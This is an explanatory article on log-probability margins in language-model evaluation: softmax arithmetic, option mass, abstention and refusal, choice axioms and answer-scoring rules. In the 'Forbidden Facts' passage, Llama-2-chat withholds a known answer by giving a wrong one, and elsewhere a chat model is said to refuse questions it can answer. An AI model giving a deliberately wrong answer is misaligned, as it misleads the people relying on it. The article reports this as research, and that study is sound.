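# Log-probability margins between two answers, and what they miss when a model can decline to answer

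## How a language model scores two possible answers

A log-probability margin is the difference between the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to two answers to the same question. A researcher picks one true answer and one false one, then calculates which is more probable and by how much. Linguists use the margin to test what models have learned about grammar, and other researchers use it to mark multiple-choice exams or to check whether training has planted a false fact. The margin may not show what the model believes, because a model in ordinary use writes its own text, which can be "I don't know", a refusal, or an answer other than the two compared.

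### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, called the context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, points out that these probabilities are a fixed function of the exact text, including line breaks and invisible characters. Mohammadi asked one model to choose between two flights, then added four invisible zero-width spaces, and the probability of the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Two answers therefore have the same context only if the text before them matches character for character.

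The probabilities start out as raw scores called logits. At each position the network computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every result is above zero and all of them sum to 1:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

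Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the vocabulary size. The natural logarithm of the resulting probability is the token's log-probability, measured in nats. It is zero when the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. A probability of one half corresponds to −0.69 nats.

Many answers are several tokens long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the context and the tokens before it (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", with probabilities of 0.62 and then 0.97, the word has a probability of 0.62 × 0.97, or about 0.60. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

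A tester can score an answer without having the model write anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the authors' Language Model Evaluation Harness, a popular testing library, does this. The tester appends the answer to the context, runs the model once over the joined text, reads the log-probability of each answer token from the position just before it, and adds these up. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the tester supplies the answer's tokens instead of letting the model choose them. It gives an exact figure for any candidate answer, whether or not the model would generate it, as the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) notes about its own scoring of 81 simple additions. To find out whether the model would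 write the answer itself, Biderman and colleagues separately check whether each answer token is also the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

### The margin and the two-way share

For two answers A and B, the margin is

m = log P(A | context) − log P(B | context)

A positive m favours A and a negative m favours B. When each answer is a single token and the researcher reads both at the same position, the softmax total is the same for both. Write Z for that total. Then log P(A) = z_A − log Z and log P(B) = z_B − log Z, and subtraction removes log Z:

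m = z_A − z_B

When two answers are single tokens following the same prompt, they share a softmax total, so the difference between their logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore treat the two differences as one measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the same quantity as the log-odds between two candidate names. Subtracting logits doesn't work for answers of several tokens, because the second token of each answer follows different text and has its own softmax total. For those answers, one has to add up each answer's token log-probabilities and compare the sums.

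Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with "Canberra" as A and "Sydney" as B. Suppose that each is one token and that the model gives them logits of 5 and 3. Suppose also that the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 80. (These are invented numbers, small enough to follow by hand.)

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
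| Canberra | 5 | 148.4 | 0.597 | −0.515 |
| Sydney | 3 | 20.1 | 0.081 | −2.515 |
| All others together | | 80.0 | 0.322 | |

The margin is −0.515 − (−2.515) = 2.0 nats, which is also 5 − 3. To express it as a percentage, one can rescale the two answers so that they sum to 1. The two-way share of A is

P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin. In the example it comes to 0.88. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 60%, then, and 88% of what the two answers hold between them; the 32% that goes to other tokens plays no part in the margin.

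Raising e to the power of the margin gives the odds of A over B. At m = 0 the two answers are equally likely. At 0.69 nats A is twice as likely as B, a two-way share of 67%, and every further 0.69 nats doubles the odds. At 4.6 nats A is about 100 times as likely as B, and its share is 99%. Some papers, such as *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), use base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of the odds adds 1 to the margin. Multiplying a base-2 margin by 0.69 converts it to nats.

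*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences that name two people and stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink; the missing last word should be "Mary", and the wrong candidate is "John". Over 100,000 examples, the right name's log-probability was on average 3.56 nats higher than the wrong name's, which is odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time. But its mean probability was only 49%. At those odds the wrong name can account for little of the other half, so most of it probably went to words that were neither name.

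### Why researchers like the measure

Written answers are hard to grade because there are many ways to say the same thing. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation and point out that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two fixed answers avoids this problem, because the tester needs no human or machine judge and no software to extract an answer from a paragraph.

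The margin is also continuous, so it shows changes too small to alter which answer is more likely. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgement in language models, 59% of the test items had a probability of "Acceptable" below 0.1. Changes in that range are negligible as probabilities but still visible on a logarithmic scale. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the margin is unaffected by anything that raises both log-probabilities equally, such as a general expectation that the next word will be a name. They even say that it measures how well the model knows the correct answer, but they warn that it can grow because the wrong answer has become less likely, even if the right one has not become more likely. Damage to the model's internals can have this effect. They advise looking at each answer's log-probability separately.

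Comparing probabilities can also test models that cannot follow instructions. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned English grammar and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, because answering takes abilities beyond knowledge of grammar that a comparison of probabilities does not require.

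However, Hu and colleagues say a comparison is fair only if both sentences carry nearly the same message, because a sentence's probability reflects how likely its message is as well as its grammar. GPT-2 gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Two rival answers to a factual question can't fully meet this condition because they say different things. "Sydney" is probably more common in English text than "Canberra", so part of the margin between them may come from word frequency rather than from which city is the capital.

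Comparing the probabilities of the two answers gives some information about whether a statement is true. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different scores rank true statements above false ones, using 48,680 statements in eight languages. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability of the judgement "True" reached 0.59 on average, and the two-way share, which rescales "True" against "False", reached 0.69. In English, the figures were 0.62 and 0.74. A result of 0.69 means that a false statement still ranks above a true one in about three pairs out of ten.

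The main practical obstacle is that many commercial interfaces hide or restrict log-probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues complain. Researchers doing this kind of work therefore tend to use models with public weights.

Linguists measure the margin on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark of such pairs, reports the margin after correcting for length and word frequency. Multiple-choice benchmarks treat the listed option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. Interpretability researchers replace some of a model's internal activations with those from another run and measure how far the margin moves, to find which components matter to the answer. After training a model on new facts, researchers can also test whether it learned them. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) compares the right answer with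 a distractor of the same type, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests implanted falsehoods with both a two-option question and an open-ended one.

### Base models, chat models and the scored position

Developers first train a base model only to continue text. They then train it further to follow instructions and reply in conversation, which makes it a chat model. A base model can take an unfinished sentence on its own as input. Input to a chat model normally goes through a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

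The scored position is the point in the text where the researcher reads the answers' probabilities. With a base model, it is usually the gap at the end of an unfinished sentence. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. Each story stopped just before the word for where the owner thinks the object is, and the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the two locations at that point. They tested both base and chat models this way, then ran an additional test on the chat models with the task phrased as a question, a format closer to their training.

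When a prompt uses a chat template, the obvious position to score is the first token of the assistant's turn. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of when to pass a question from a small model to a large one, applies the template with the Qwen3 models' explicit reasoning mode switched off, then reads the answer labels' logits. Its "probability margin" is the gap between the top two labels' rescaled probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1 and is not in nats. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scores six complete replies to each item in the assistant's turn and takes the reply with the highest score per token as the model's choice.

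A chat model may well begin its reply with "The capital", "Good question" or "I" instead of a bare answer. Researchers can avoid this by starting the reply with an answer stem, such as "The answer is", so that the next token should be an answer. But the stem replaces the part of the reply in which the model might have declined to answer.

### What a model may produce instead

Anything a model may produce other than the two scored answers is a third outcome. The kinds differ a good deal in what they suggest about the model, as some invented replies to the Australian question show:

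| Third outcome | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Stated ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Withholding | "I'd rather not say", from a model that replies "Canberra" under other instructions |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Hedging | "It could be Canberra or Sydney." |
| Another answer | "Melbourne" |
| Malformed text | A row of brackets, or the question copied back |

The reply "The capital is Canberra" also differs from both scored strings at its first token, although it agrees with A. A reply that matches neither string may therefore still agree with one of the answers.

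A model abstains when it declines to choose an answer. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) give three grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or answering may conflict with human values. They treat abstention as a scale from 0 (a plain answer) to 1 (a full refusal), with replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." in between. They count offering several views without a preference and disputing the question as abstention, but class ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also counts a reply as an abstention when the model makes assumptions to answer. Two studies could therefore report different abstention rates for the same replies.

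Refusal, in the narrower sense, is abstention in which the model says that it will not or cannot help. Withholding is harder to detect, because a model may say "I don't know" either when it lacks the answer or when it has the answer and keeps it back. No single reply can show which is true, so distinguishing them requires a second condition in which the model gives the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, set up such a pair of conditions. They told Meta's Llama-2-chat to complete factual statements truthfully in one word while avoiding a forbidden word. When the forbidden word was the irrelevant "floor", the smallest version of the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3% as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge. Across their dataset, forbidding the correct answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average compared with forbidding a wrong one, a fall of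 over 6.9 nats in log-odds. These odds compare the correct answer with all other possible outputs, not with a single rival. The model often withheld the forbidden answer by giving a wrong one instead of staying silent or saying "I don't know".

The suppression also affected an answer that was not forbidden. When Wang and colleagues kept "floor" as the forbidden word but described the assistant as being "from California", the probability of "California" dropped to 17.7% and "San Francisco", which is not a state, became the top answer. Replacing the output of a single internal component with its output from the unaltered prompt made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

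## What the margin leaves out by arithmetic

The margin between two answers stays the same however much probability the model gives to everything else. In the Canberra example, the exponentials of the other tokens' logits added up to 80. Suppose a new instruction raises that sum to 8,000, mostly by raising the logits of words that open a refusal, and leaves the logits of the two cities at 5 and 3. The probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.60 to 0.018, and that of "Sydney" from 0.08 to 0.0025. The margin is still 2.0 nats, because both probabilities are divided by the same softmax total, which cancels.

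### Option mass and two-way share

Write M for the option mass, the total probability that the model gives to the two answers, and s for the two-way share of A. Then

P(A) = M × s

P(B) = M × (1 − s)

P(third outcome) = 1 − M

Dividing the first line by the second gives s / (1 − s), so

m = log [s / (1 − s)]

and M has gone. Three probabilities that sum to 1 have two free values. The margin fixes s, and recovering all three probabilities takes M as well. Two invented models show how far apart the same margin can lie:

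| | Model that mostly answers | Model that mostly declines |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| P(B) | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| P(third outcome) | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| Option mass M | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Two-way share s | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Margin m | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |

In a thousand sampled replies, the model that mostly answers would give A or B about 900 times, and the model that mostly declines would do so about 9 times. Both have a margin of ln 2. Measuring the margin more precisely would not tell them apart, because the margin does not depend on M.

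### What a given margin does settle

The combined probability of the two answers, M, cannot exceed 1, so P(A) cannot exceed s, which is A's share of M. P(A) is therefore at most two thirds when the margin is 0.69 nats, and at most 0.88 when it is 2.0. The margin sets no positive lower limit on P(A), because M can be arbitrarily close to zero at any margin.

One can also work out how much option mass A needs in order to be likelier than all third outcomes put together. The condition is M × s > 1 − M, which rearranges to

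M > 1 / (1 + s)

The threshold is 0.6 for both models in the table. The first is well above it and the second is well below. A stronger preference for A lowers the threshold only a little, from 0.67 when the two answers are equally likely to 0.503 when A has 99% of the two-way share, and it never falls below 0.5.

This threshold treats the third outcome as a single token, but it usually includes many. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so A only has to be more probable than each other token individually. Suppose A has probability 0.20, B has 0.10, and the other 0.70 is spread over hundreds of tokens, none above 0.05. Greedy decoding writes A, while random sampling produces a third outcome 70% of the time. Many of those tokens may start the same kind of reply, since "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" can each begin a refusal.

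The formulas also assume that only one of the outcomes can happen. Single tokens at the same position meet that condition, but strings of several tokens may not. Adding up the log-probabilities of a string's tokens gives the log-probability that a reply *begins* with the string, so the score for "Canberra" includes replies such as "Canberra or Sydney, I'm not sure". If one answer's tokens are the start of the other's, as can happen with "New York" and "New York City", the margin can never favor the longer answer, whatever the question.

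Scoring each answer with an end marker, the token that closes the model's reply, solves this problem. With the marker added, "New York" and "New York City" are different complete replies, and the model can give only one of them. M is then the probability that the model's entire reply is exactly one of the two answers. This standard is strict, since "Canberra." with a full stop counts as a third outcome.

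### Margins near zero

A margin near zero is an unreliable sign that a model would decline to answer, even if a model that doesn't know the answer should have no strong preference. Probabilities of 0.5 for each answer and 0 for abstaining give a margin of zero, but a model with those probabilities never abstains and picks an answer at random. Probabilities of 0.0099 and 0.0001 for the answers and 0.99 for abstaining give a margin of 4.6 nats, but a model with those probabilities abstains 99 times in 100. A chat model that has learned to refuse questions on some subject could have probabilities like these if it knows the answer but withholds it.

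A near-zero margin is also ambiguous. It may reflect ignorance, indifference between the two answers, or strong reasons on both sides. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes these cases for people asked to choose between two outcomes, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. In the paper's model, a person has several priorities, and each supplies evidence for one option or the other. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately, then calculates the sum of the two totals and the difference between them.

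If the total evidence for the two answers is small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the total is large but the difference is small relative to it, the person is in conflict, as when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers. A forced choice depends only on the difference. If the thresholds for the total and for the ratio of difference to total are both 0.25, a value Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, then evidence of 0.25 against 0.05 gives a clear choice. Evidence of 0.6 against 0.4 gives conflict, even though the difference is 0.2 in both cases.

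Researchers usually learn preferences from such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one option. It often uses the logistic function, as the two-way share does. Flanigan and Si prove that models of this kind are the special case of theirs in which both thresholds are zero and each priority is used on its own to judge every case. In that special case, nobody is undecided, and a person chooses at random when the evidence is balanced.

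They also looked for signs of indecision in 20 interview transcripts from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three choices. Eighteen participants hesitated, argued both sides or said that the choice was hard at least once, and eight did so for two or more of the choices. A record of only the chosen patients would omit this indecision, including one participant's remark, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

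Flanigan and Si simulated people who, whenever they were undecided, chose by coin flip, by their top priority or by resemblance to themselves. The weights learned for their priorities were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Compared with the best available decisions, those based on the learned weights lost at most 2.6% on average, but the worst single decision lost 17% to 39%. Letting the simulated people report indecision mostly made learning faster, and a general "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for indifference and conflict. In the simulations, people report indecision honestly and the researcher picks each question for what it will reveal, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

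The comparison with language models is limited because Flanigan and Si's total measures evidence, whereas option mass, M, measures how likely the model is to give either answer. Reporting M alongside the margin would show how often a model gives neither answer, but not whether it was ignorant, indifferent or torn.

### Which, if one of these two?

The two-way share, s, is the probability that the model answers A, given that it answers either A or B: P(A | A or B). If software blocks every token except A and B and then samples, the model writes A with exactly this probability. The margin can also reveal a preference that is hard to see in the model's replies. If a model declines 99 times in 100 and splits the remaining 1% between A and B in a ratio of 99 to 1, it plainly favours A over B, but someone who reads only its replies could miss that.

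The share still describes the cases where the model answers in the context the researcher measured. With an option mass of 0.009, those are 9 replies in a thousand. The share doesn't show whether the same preference would appear if the prompt told the model to pick one of the two, because that prompt is a different context.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated in 1959 what has to hold for the odds between two options to carry over from one set of options to another. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of A over B to be the same in every set that contains both. It is a version of independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option which is neither A nor B should not affect the choice between them. Luce also proved that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a fixed positive strength v and

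P(A) = v(A) / (sum of v over all the options)

Softmax gives each token a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. If a researcher takes one fixed distribution, discards every token except A and B, and rescales their probabilities, the odds between A and B stay the same by definition. A check that the odds are unchanged would therefore pass for any model.

Adding an option to the prompt can change the margin between A and B, because the model reads the new option with the rest of the text and computes new logits for both, which may move by different amounts. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, point out that a model's answer to a lettered list comes from a position that can draw on the whole list, so the axiom holds only if the model happens to ignore the other options. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, on lettered questions and then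 added one irrelevant option to each test question. About 3% of the answers moved from one original option to another, and about 4 percentage points of probability moved among the original options. When they picked the most disruptive of ten irrelevant options, about 12% of the answers moved from one original option to another.

Luce's axiom is not always reasonable, even for people. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's formula gives each option a probability of one third. A sensible commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, so the odds of car over red bus would change from 1:1 to 2:1.

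### A test of an added option

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how far an added option moves the margin. They preregistered their hypotheses, test items and analysis. They tested Jev 1.13.0, a commercial service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were mostly customer requests, and the options were labels for what the customer wanted.

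For each text, they took the right label as A and the strongest wrong label as B. They measured the log-odds between A and B with only those two in the list, then added an option C and measured again. They averaged over both orders of A and B and ran every list twice, because Jev gives slightly different figures for identical requests. The main analysis used the 647 texts on which both labels had at least 5% support in a preliminary run.

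All five kinds of added option changed the log-odds between A and B. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved them by 0.20 to 0.23 nats after correcting for noise. Repeated requests differed by 0.15 to 0.17 nats on the same comparison. If Jev scored each option separately and then rescaled the scores, adding C could not have changed the odds between A and B, however much probability C received. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev's score for each option depends on the others in the list, though they did not test the mechanism directly.

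Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label had the largest effect, moving the log-odds by 0.43 to 0.52 nats on the customer requests. The right label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's formula predicts about 0.49. Jev thus divided the probability much as the commuter does when the blue bus is added, except that the paraphrase took about a third of the probability it shared with the wrong label, instead of half. Longer lists moved the log-odds further, by about 1 nat at 255 options when the extra labels were unrelated to the texts.

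A shift of 0.3 nats can move a probability of 0.70 as low as 0.63 or as high as 0.76. It rarely changes which label ranks first. On one of the two sets of customer requests, adding an option other than the paraphrase changed the top choice for 5% to 6% of the texts. The shift would matter more to someone who reads the size of a margin as the strength of a belief than to someone who only wants the top answer.

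For comparison, the researchers listed the options in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B-Base and read the probability of each label, which is much closer to the usual way to measure a margin. Adding one option moved the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, compared with at most 0.03 nats for a model that scores each option separately. The Qwen test was exploratory, and the model chose the right label on only 55% of the disputed texts when it had two options, so its preferences may have been weak.

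Asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each label also made the scores stable, but picking the label with the highest "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from a list. Teng and colleagues lost less than one point of accuracy with a similar design, probably because they had trained their models for it. Their score for an option is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it is also a margin and leaves out any reply that is neither.

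Two other works support this with weaker evidence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models' logits against six conditions for consistent choice and finds that independence from irrelevant alternatives is the weakest across all the models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. With all the options listed, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had received very little probability, might change these to 75% and 15%. The margin would fall from 2.5 to 1.6 nats.

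The two-way share from an open question therefore doesn't predict the result of a prompt that lists the two answers, and neither one predicts what happens when the list includes "I don't know". None of the options that Rajput and colleagues added let the model decline.

### Why interpretability researchers want the other tokens to cancel

The margin is a poor guide to abstention because it ignores anything that raises the log-probabilities of both answers equally, but researchers who trace a model's internal workings often want this property. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the difference in logits partly because it leaves out any component that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a component helps GPT-2 small complete the sentences about Mary and John with a name, but it doesn't affect which name the model chooses.

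Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda altered the sentences so that GPT-2 small gave the original right name an average probability of only 0.03, then restored one component at a time to its state in the unaltered run. A harmful component could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03. They counted an effect as real only if it lay two standard deviations from the average, which required a fall of about 0.027. One component known to be harmful lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it was not counted. When the sentence contained three unrelated names, the original name's probability was 0.0005. Both known harmful components then went undetected by probability but still showed up in the logit difference.

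Another reason to use the logit difference is that components add to logits, not to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

Their warning that the difference can rise because the wrong answer fell applies especially to these experiments. The altered prompt usually makes the wrong answer highly probable, and any damage that flattens the model's predictions will lower that probability. Suppose the right answer, A, has a probability of 0.02 and the wrong answer, B, has 0.50, and an intervention cuts B to 0.05 without changing A. The margin rises by 2.3 nats, from −3.2 to −0.9, which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. But the model is no more likely to give A than before, and its option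 mass has dropped from 0.52 to 0.07. The margin can also stay the same when the model's behavior changes. An intervention that makes the model refuse by raising only the logits of words that open a refusal would leave the margin unchanged.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, report both logits and probabilities in a study of how models answer four-option questions. For each layer of the network, they plot the scores of the four answer letters and the highest score of any other token in the vocabulary. The plot shows whether an answer letter scores higher than every other token, which the differences between the letters' scores cannot show. But it includes only the highest-scoring other token, so it may understate the probability of a refusal that could begin with several different words.

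## How scoring choices change the margin

An evaluator can compute the two log-probabilities in a margin in several ways for the same model and question. The choice affects the size of the margin and sometimes its sign. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a multiple-choice test of language models, compared three scoring rules and found that they gave the same answer only 58.0% of the time in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

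### Totals and averages

Every further token in an answer adds a log-probability of zero or less, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. Many evaluators correct for this by dividing the total by the number of tokens, which can reverse the margin:

| | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Answer B | 6 | −9.0 | −1.5 |
| Margin (A minus B) | | +3.0 | −0.5 |

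The totals make A about 20 times as likely as B, while the averages favour B. Only the total is the log-probability that the model would write the answer. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out that scores stop being true probabilities once they are divided by length. The option mass and the two-way share therefore have to come from totals, and a per-token margin of 0.69 nats doesn't mean one answer is twice as likely as the other.

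Dividing by length can also overcorrect. The later tokens of a word are often almost certain once the model has written the first, so they barely lower the total log-probability but still add to the length it is divided by. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.97, and another has one token with a probability of 0.50. The one-token answer is more likely, at 0.50 against 0.30, but the two-token answer has the higher average log-probability, at −0.60 against −0.69. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this effect in a test of subject-verb agreement, where after the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average than their one-token plural forms, even when the sentence needed the plural.

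Per-character scores don't depend on how a tokenizer splits words. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), per-character scores often ranked answers better than per-token scores on two benchmarks, though not for every training method. Dividing by bytes complicates comparisons across languages, because a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin one takes one, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes. The same margin in nats would therefore shrink more in Khmer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) tests some pairs in which the vocative form of a noun is on average 0.46 tokens longer than the nominative, and reports results using both total and average scores.

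### Answer text or option letter

An evaluator can score the text of each answer, or list the answers under letters and score the letters. Letters are usually single tokens, so length no longer matters, but the model has to connect each letter with its answer. Training can improve this skill without improving the scores of the answer texts. *Punching Above Their Weight* reports that models trained to give the right letter were consistently less accurate when the same weights were used to rank the full answers by log-probability.

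Qian and colleagues compared two scoring setups on six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on different text. One setup scored the text of each answer without listing the answers in the prompt, and the other listed them with letters and scored the letters. The two setups ranked the models largely in reverse order (a rank correlation of −0.6), and the training text that ranked first under text scoring ranked last under letter scoring. The setups also differed in how they turned log-probabilities into a final score, so the switch from text to letters may explain only part of the reversal. Across their experiments, text scoring worked better for small models, and letter scoring became more competitive as models grew.

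Models may also favour a particular letter or position. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "A" under both orders of the same list. If such a bias adds b nats to whichever answer comes first, a margin of m becomes m + b in one order and m − b in the other, and the average of the two is m. Another way to limit the effect of order is to count only the pairs on which a model chooses the same answer in both orders. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* also reports accuracy on this subset.

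### Several wordings of one answer

"USA", "United States" and "United States of America" are all correct answers to the question of which North American country has the most people. Because these strings divide a limited amount of probability between them, each gets less than the idea they share. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" becomes the more probable answer. In another example, GPT-3 completes a sentence about why a bar closed, and "it was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16 while "it was 3:30AM" has one of about −20. A harmless change of wording can therefore move a margin by about 4 nats, or a factor of about 55 in the odds.

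The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer before taking logarithms:

m = log [sum of P over wordings of A] − log [sum of P over wordings of B]

Suppose a model is asked what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and it gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.05, "bathtub" 0.30 and "puddle" 0.08. The margin of "whirlpool bath" over "puddle" is −0.47 nats. Counting "bathtub" as another wording of the same answer raises the margin to +1.48.

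The trouble is finding all the wordings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, say that researchers rarely know the full list, since a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and many may be partial synonyms. They did work out when the missing wordings cannot change which answer wins: the probability outside the listed answers has to be smaller than the gap between the top two. For two answers this means

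1 − P(A) − P(B) < P(A) − P(B)

which simplifies to P(A) > 0.5. Below that, unlisted wordings of B could in principle outweigh A. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes a cheaper precaution, which is to keep the formatting consistent and repeat the test with several answer formats.

### The neutral-context correction

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only one wording per answer. It divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "because" or "? the answer is:". In logarithms,

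score(A) = log P(A | question) − log P(A | neutral text)

Subtracting B's score from A's gives

corrected margin = margin after the question − margin after the neutral text

A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" is improbable after both the question and the neutral text, so much of the effect of its rarity cancels. In the Canberra example, the margin was 2.0 nats. If "Sydney" is three times as likely as "Canberra" after the neutral text, the margin for that text is −1.1 nats, and the corrected margin is 3.1. The corrected score measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, not how likely the model is to give that answer.

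Holtzman and colleagues tried the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, with 16 test sets. It had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 63% to 87% of them, depending on the size of the model. The share was lowest for the largest GPT-3, whose results varied a good deal by benchmark (percentage correct):

| Benchmark | Total | Per token | Neutral-context correction |
|---|---|---|---|
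| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Average log-probabilities do best on HellaSwag, perhaps because many of its wrong endings read strangely on their own. Total log-probabilities do best on ARC-Easy, perhaps because many of its right answers are stock phrases.

To test whether competing wordings were the cause, they reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence after two different contexts. With only one string to score, no wordings compete, and all three methods must make the same choice. They conclude that competition was the main reason plain totals had done badly. The results support this only modestly. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of totals at four of the eight model sizes, lowered it at three and made no difference at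 one.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to remove the competition by listing the answers in the prompt, so that the model would put its probability on those exact wordings. This raised the total probability on the listed answers (the option mass), especially when the prompt included a solved example, but accuracy did not always improve. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, two base models tended to become less accurate as their option mass rose (rank correlations of −0.84), while two models trained to follow instructions almost always became more accurate (1.00 and 0.98). The question and the list of answers had different effects. Adding the question to a prompt raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average but option mass by only 3.

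The neutral-context correction always helped when the prompt did not list the answers, but it generally made the strongest models less accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommended it only for base models, with prompts that do not list the answers. They also found that the correction is biased against answers that suit many questions. Such an answer has a high probability after the neutral text, so its score drops even when it is right.

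Later results also show that raising option mass doesn't always improve accuracy. Guo and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models whether their own answers to MMLU questions were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the position where a software library reads them. Scoring the labels "A" and "B" after an answer stem raised the median option mass above 0.999, but the two-way share was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its ranking score was 0.63, compared with 0.66 before, where 0.5 is chance. In another task, forecasting whether a reader would answer a question correctly, an answer stem raised the ranking score from 0.49 to 0.62.

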